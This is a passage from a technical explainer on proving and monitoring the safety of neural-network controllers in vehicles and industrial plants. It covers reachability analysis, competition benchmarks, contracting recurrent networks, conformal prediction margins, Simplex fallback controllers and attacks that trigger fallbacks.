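Here $F(x)$ is the motion of the system without control, $u(x)$ the network's command, $B$ the effect of that command, $\epsilon$ a disturbance from an allowed set $E$, and $\Delta t$ the time step. If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for every step the software computed.

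The bounds can widen even when the real system settles. Suppose a tank's level is within 10 centimetres of its target, and the controller corrects half of the gap at every step. If the software bounds the level and the correction separately, it has to allow for a level 10 centimetres too high combined with an upward correction of 5 centimetres.

| Step | True range | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
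| 0 | ±10 cm | ±10 cm |
| 1 | ±5 cm | ±15 cm |
| 5 | ±0.3 cm | ±76 cm |
| 10 | ±0.01 cm | ±577 cm |

The software can avoid this by keeping each state as a formula in the starting state, which here is half of the previous gap. Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, treats the state and the command together within each step. By default, it discards the links between state variables from one step to the next and restores them only where this quick method fails to prove safety.

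The shape used to enclose the possible states also matters. Suppose those states form a square that rotates by 45 degrees at each step, and the software uses upright boxes. At each step it rotates the previous box and encloses it in a new one, which must be 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, did better than CLIPPER on simulated vehicles that turn.

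### What current tools can verify

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools based on these methods performed in an annual competition on 12 benchmarks, some of which have several versions.

| Task | Control steps | Verified by |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 50 in 5 s | All four tools, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 50 in 5 s | Two tools, in 33 s and 58 min |
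| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 30 in 6 s | Two tools, in 135 and 412 s |
| The same robot, adversarial training | 30 in 6 s | All four tools, in 2 to 33 s |
| Pole balancing on a cart | 500 in 10 s | One tool, with starting ranges cut to 40% |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 in 40 s | None |

The cruise-control proof covers only one manoeuvre, in which the car ahead brakes, and a range of starting speeds 0.2 m/s wide for each car. In the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". Another tool proved the docking requirement only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Adversarial training of the robot's controller cut CORA's verification time from 412 to 2.3 seconds.

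CLIPPER was not in the competition. On the previous year's tasks, converted to discrete time steps, it certified six of the eight cases in which the requirement holds, while CORA certified five. CLIPPER failed on the quadrotor and docking tasks.

All the competition's networks are feedforward controllers that read only the current state. None has more than about a thousand neurons or 12 inputs. With a recurrent controller, the software would also have to track the hidden state, so a hidden state of 64 numbers would add 64 variables. For a motion predictor, the software would also need a model of how other drivers react to the car.

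These proofs also cover only a few seconds. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) notes that the competition's tools verify behaviour only over a bounded time. A proof for unlimited time needs an invariant, which is a set of safe states that the loop can't leave. In the tank example, each step shrinks a gap of up to 10 centimetres to at most 5, and a disturbance can add up to 5 centimetres, so the level never leaves the ±10 centimetre range. Checking one step is enough to prove this for all later steps.

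*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this idea to cruise control. Its comparison with finite-time tools began with a region containing just 0.009 per cent of the states that its own method had verified. But even a proof with no time limit depends on the plant model, which a worn pump or a new valve can make wrong.

### Networks with stability built in

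A developer can also choose a network that training can't make unstable. For a single recurrent weight, one could train a number $\theta$ and use $\tanh(\theta)$ as the weight, which is always between −1 and 1. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, do something similar for whole matrices. Their networks (RENs) compute

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B_1 w_t + B_2 x_t + b_h, \qquad w_t = \sigma(D_{11} w_t + C_1 h_t + D_{12} x_t + b_w)$$

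where $h_t$ is the hidden state and $x_t$ the input. The vector $w_t$ appears on both sides of its equation, so the software has to find values that balance it, hence the word "equilibrium". The output is a weighted sum of $h_t$, $w_t$ and $x_t$.

Every REN of this kind is contracting, which means that two copies with different starting states but the same inputs converge:

$$|h_t^a - h_t^b| \le K\alpha^t\,|h_0^a - h_0^b|, \qquad \alpha < 1$$

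If $K$ is 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, a starting difference of 1 shrinks to at most 0.085 after 30 steps. In a plant, the effect of a false reading on the network's memory would fade the same way once true readings resumed. The developer can also limit the network's gain (how much it magnifies a change in the inputs) before training, instead of calculating a Lipschitz constant afterwards.

A tight limit reduces accuracy. Revay and colleagues trained RENs to predict vibrations in an F-16 fighter's structure, and used a gradient search to look for the largest gain that actually occurred.

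| Gain limit | Largest gain found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 61 | 17.2% |
| 40 | 37 | 20.1% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |

Limiting the gain of a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) to 10 almost doubled its error, while a limit of 100 added only one percentage point. With a loose limit or none, RENs were slightly more accurate than an LSTM of similar size. A plain recurrent network was typically about ten times as sensitive as a REN.

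RENs are slow on graphics cards because of the equation for $w_t$. *R2DN* (2025) replaces it with an ordinary feedforward network of limited gain, and reports 12.6 microseconds per step instead of 283 on the same F-16 data, with slightly lower accuracy. Its experiments cover contracting models without a chosen gain limit, so they don't show how much such a limit would worsen this design's performance.

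A limit on the controller's gain can help prove that the whole loop is stable. If the controller magnifies a change at most 10 times and the plant passes on at most 0.05 of the result, each trip around the loop at least halves the change, and all the trips together can at most double the original disturbance. With a controller gain of 20, the product of the two gains would be 1 and this argument would no longer prove stability, though the loop might still be stable.

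### Unfamiliar inputs and the cost of alarms

Few models in cars and plants come with such proofs, so the system needs protection while it runs. A detector, for example, can flag inputs unlike the training data by measuring how far they lie from familiar ones, or how much several separately trained models disagree. Checking that each reading is within its normal range isn't enough, because a high pump speed and a low flow may each occur every day but together could mean a blocked pipe.

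These detectors can miss dangerous inputs that look ordinary. In the *Shifts* tests, uncertainty estimates barely distinguished familiar traffic scenes from unfamiliar ones. Testers should attack the model and its detector together, as with other defences.

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many alarms. A plant that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so a rate of 0.1 per cent gives about 86 false alarms. If each took an operator 10 minutes to investigate, investigating them all would take more than 14 hours. The example requirement allows one false alarm a week, or about 0.00017 per cent of decisions. A car that makes ten decisions a second would have 36 false alarms an hour at the 0.1 per cent rate, far too many if each one made it stop.

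Waiting for three alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, because an unusual condition usually lasts for more than one reading. Independent false alarms would occur three in a row about once in 32 years. But if each flagged second has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the 86 flagged seconds form about nine episodes a day, and about seven of those last at least three seconds. The developer has to measure the rate on long recordings, because multiplying probabilities can underestimate it by a factor of tens of thousands.

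### A safety margin from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin around its next forecast, without any knowledge of the model's internals. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) applies it to predictors of other road users' paths. Let $R_1, \dots, R_n$ be past distances between forecast and actual positions, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of a miss. The margin $C$ is the $k$th smallest of these errors, and

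$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil, \qquad \Pr(R_{n+1} \le C) \ge 1-\delta$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine past forecasts missed by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9 metres. For 80 per cent coverage, $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin is 1.1 metres. The reasoning is that the next error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list, so it has an 80 per cent chance of being among the lowest eight. For 90 per cent coverage, the margin is 1.9 metres. For 95 per cent, $k$ would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the developer needs at least 19.

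The planner then treats everything within the margin as possibly occupied. Two cars 1.7 metres wide, centred in neighbouring 3.7-metre lanes, are 2 metres apart. A margin of 1.1 metres leaves 90 centimetres of that gap free, and a margin of 1.9 metres leaves only 10.

The coverage is an average over all scenes. If cut-ins make up 2 per cent of scenes and the margin is too small in every one of them, overall coverage can still be 98 per cent. A developer can calculate a separate margin for cut-ins, but only with enough recorded cut-ins.

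### When the margin stops working

The formula requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) calls this assumption unreasonable for time series. A predictor that has just misjudged a driver will probably misjudge the same driver again a tenth of a second later. Using one error from each of many separate drives is safer, but doesn't help if conditions change. If every error in the list above grew by half in a new city, only six of the nine would be within 1.1 metres.

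An attacker breaks the assumption by choosing movements that cause large errors. In the false lane change that Zhang and colleagues produced, the average deviation rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, beyond the 1.1-metre margin.

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the margin after each result. A common rule is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \eta\,(\delta - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.05$, one miss lowers $\delta_t$ from 0.20 to 0.16. In the example, $k$ then rises to 9 and the margin to 1.9 metres. After four forecasts within the margin, $\delta_t$ returns to 0.20 and the margin to 1.1 metres.

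Widening the margin around forecasts after a miss and narrowing it after accurate forecasts controls the share of misses in the long run, but the first miss happens before the margin grows. A car also can't measure the error of a six-second forecast until six seconds have passed. An attacker could drive normally until the margin shrank and then swerve.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) argues that when the margin makes a car more cautious, other drivers respond, so the errors used to set the margin no longer apply. He therefore recalculates the margin and the car's behaviour in turn until they settle. In simulations with two or three road users, this raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent compared with other conformal methods. *When Environments Shift* (2026) instead uses a generative model to produce synthetic data for the new conditions, and enlarges the margin to allow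 for the difference between synthetic and real data.

Other methods widen the margin to allow for an attack. If an attacker can change the input by at most $r$ and the model's gain is at most $L$, the forecast can move by at most $Lr$. If $L$ is 2 and false positions change the history by 0.25 metres in total, the margin grows from 1.1 to 1.6 metres. This works for falsified data because the real car's future path stays the same. A driver who really moves differently also changes that path, so the old errors are a poor guide to errors on the new one.

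*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes versions that obtain the allowance from randomised smoothing or from bounds on the network. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) instead calculate the margin from errors under attack. They found that calibrating with a suitable attack strength keeps coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths in operation, but the developer still has to guess that range. For network intrusion detectors, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) proposes scores that the attacker's changes do not affect. A plant could do the same by computing its score only from sensors the intruder cannot reach.

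### Handing over to a simpler controller

In a Simplex arrangement, a neural network runs the system until a monitor switches to a simpler controller that engineers have checked. The checked controller only needs to keep the system safe, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so it may drive slowly or stop. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also return control to the network once the system is safe and stable.

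The monitor has to switch to the simple, checked controller while that controller can still recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested this on a motor that balances a pendulum upright. They calculated a region of angles and speeds from which the simple controller can restore balance, and described it with one number, $x^{\top}Px$, where $x$ is the state and $P$ is a fixed matrix. The simple controller takes over when this number reaches 1, and the network regains control only when the number falls below 0.1. If both thresholds were 1, the system could switch back and forth continually.

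The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds, on a part of the computer isolated from the neural network. It also switches if the network's output is late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest output took 3.98 milliseconds, barely within the 4-millisecond control period.

One bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. The monitor should therefore test the predicted next state, but Nesti and colleagues left this out to save computing time. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments, which is weak evidence that an attacker couldn't cause it.

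The same calculation gives the safety margin for a handover in the example tank. Suppose the fallback closes the inlet valve, which takes 2 minutes, and the neural controller could at worst let in 30 litres a second more than flows out, raising the level by 9 centimetres a minute. The water could rise 18 centimetres while the valve closes and another 9 between the monitor's once-a-minute checks. The sensor may also read 5 centimetres too low, so the monitor has to act when the measured level is 32 centimetres below the rim. If the engineer assumed the usual surplus of 10 litres a second, the margin would be only 14 centimetres, and the tank could overflow after the worst command.

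A fixed threshold like this is simple but cautious. A faster computer could run a short reachability calculation before each command and switch only if the next few moments might be unsafe. Either way, the monitor needs accurate sensor readings. On a rover that Nesti and colleagues also built, the monitor used LiDAR distances, while camera images went only to the neural network. An altered image couldn't affect that monitor, but a false LiDAR reading could cause errors in both the monitor and the network.

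*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) combines conformal margins for familiar conditions with a safe fallback controller for unfamiliar ones.

### Stopping a car and stopping a plant

| Fallback | Time needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Car slows and leaves a larger gap | A few seconds | The hazard may still be ahead |
| Car stops in its lane | 10 s and 150 m, from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² | Traffic behind may hit it |
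| Car pulls over | Depends on the road | Needs a free space and working sensors |
| Plant returns to conventional control | Short, if staff and equipment are ready | Staff may be out of practice |
| Plant shuts down | Possibly hours | Customers may lose their supply |

A car can often stop within seconds, but a tunnel, a level crossing or a fast lane is a bad place to stop. Robotaxis that stopped during San Francisco's power cut added to congestion. The safest fallback depends on the location, so the car has to choose one before it loses the sensors or map it would need.

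Stopping one part of a plant can endanger another. If an operator closes the inlet of the example tank while 20 litres a second flow out, 3 metres of water last only 50 minutes. A treatment process may also need several hours to shut down in the right order. Something has to control the pumps and valves during that time, so the plant needs a working conventional controller as well as a stop button. Operators should practise using the controller, because it may fail if nobody has run it for years.

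If the neural network is only an anomaly detector, the plant can run without it, but staff should compare readings by hand or rely on simple rules until the detector is back.

### Attacks that trigger the fallback

Someone who wants to stop a car or cut off a town's water may find it easier to trigger the fallback than to mislead the model. A weaving driver could make a conservative monitor stop the car in a fast lane. Patterns that slow the car's tracker could trip its watchdog timer. In a plant, an intruder could report an impossible tank level, causing the safety system to close the inlet.

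An intruder can also cause harmless alarms for weeks until the operators raise the threshold or switch the detector off, and then begin the real attack. If many cars use the same software, one trick could stop them all and leave remote staff with more requests than they can answer.

Requiring two independent sensors to agree before a shutdown makes false shutdowns harder to trigger but real faults easier to miss. If each sensor independently detects 90 per cent of real faults, both will detect the same fault only 81 per cent of the time. A better compromise is to let one sensor trigger a mild response, such as a larger gap between cars or a lower tank level, and require two for a full stop. The system still has to stop on one sensor's signal if waiting for the second could cause an accident.

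Testers should search for inputs that trigger the fallback as thoroughly as they search for inputs that cause bad forecasts, and measure the harm in a closed-loop test. Under the example requirement for the car, the fallback takes control after two late forecasts in a row. At ten forecasts a second, an attacker could trigger it by slowing the computer for only about a fifth of a second, so the tester should check what happens when another car is following one second behind.
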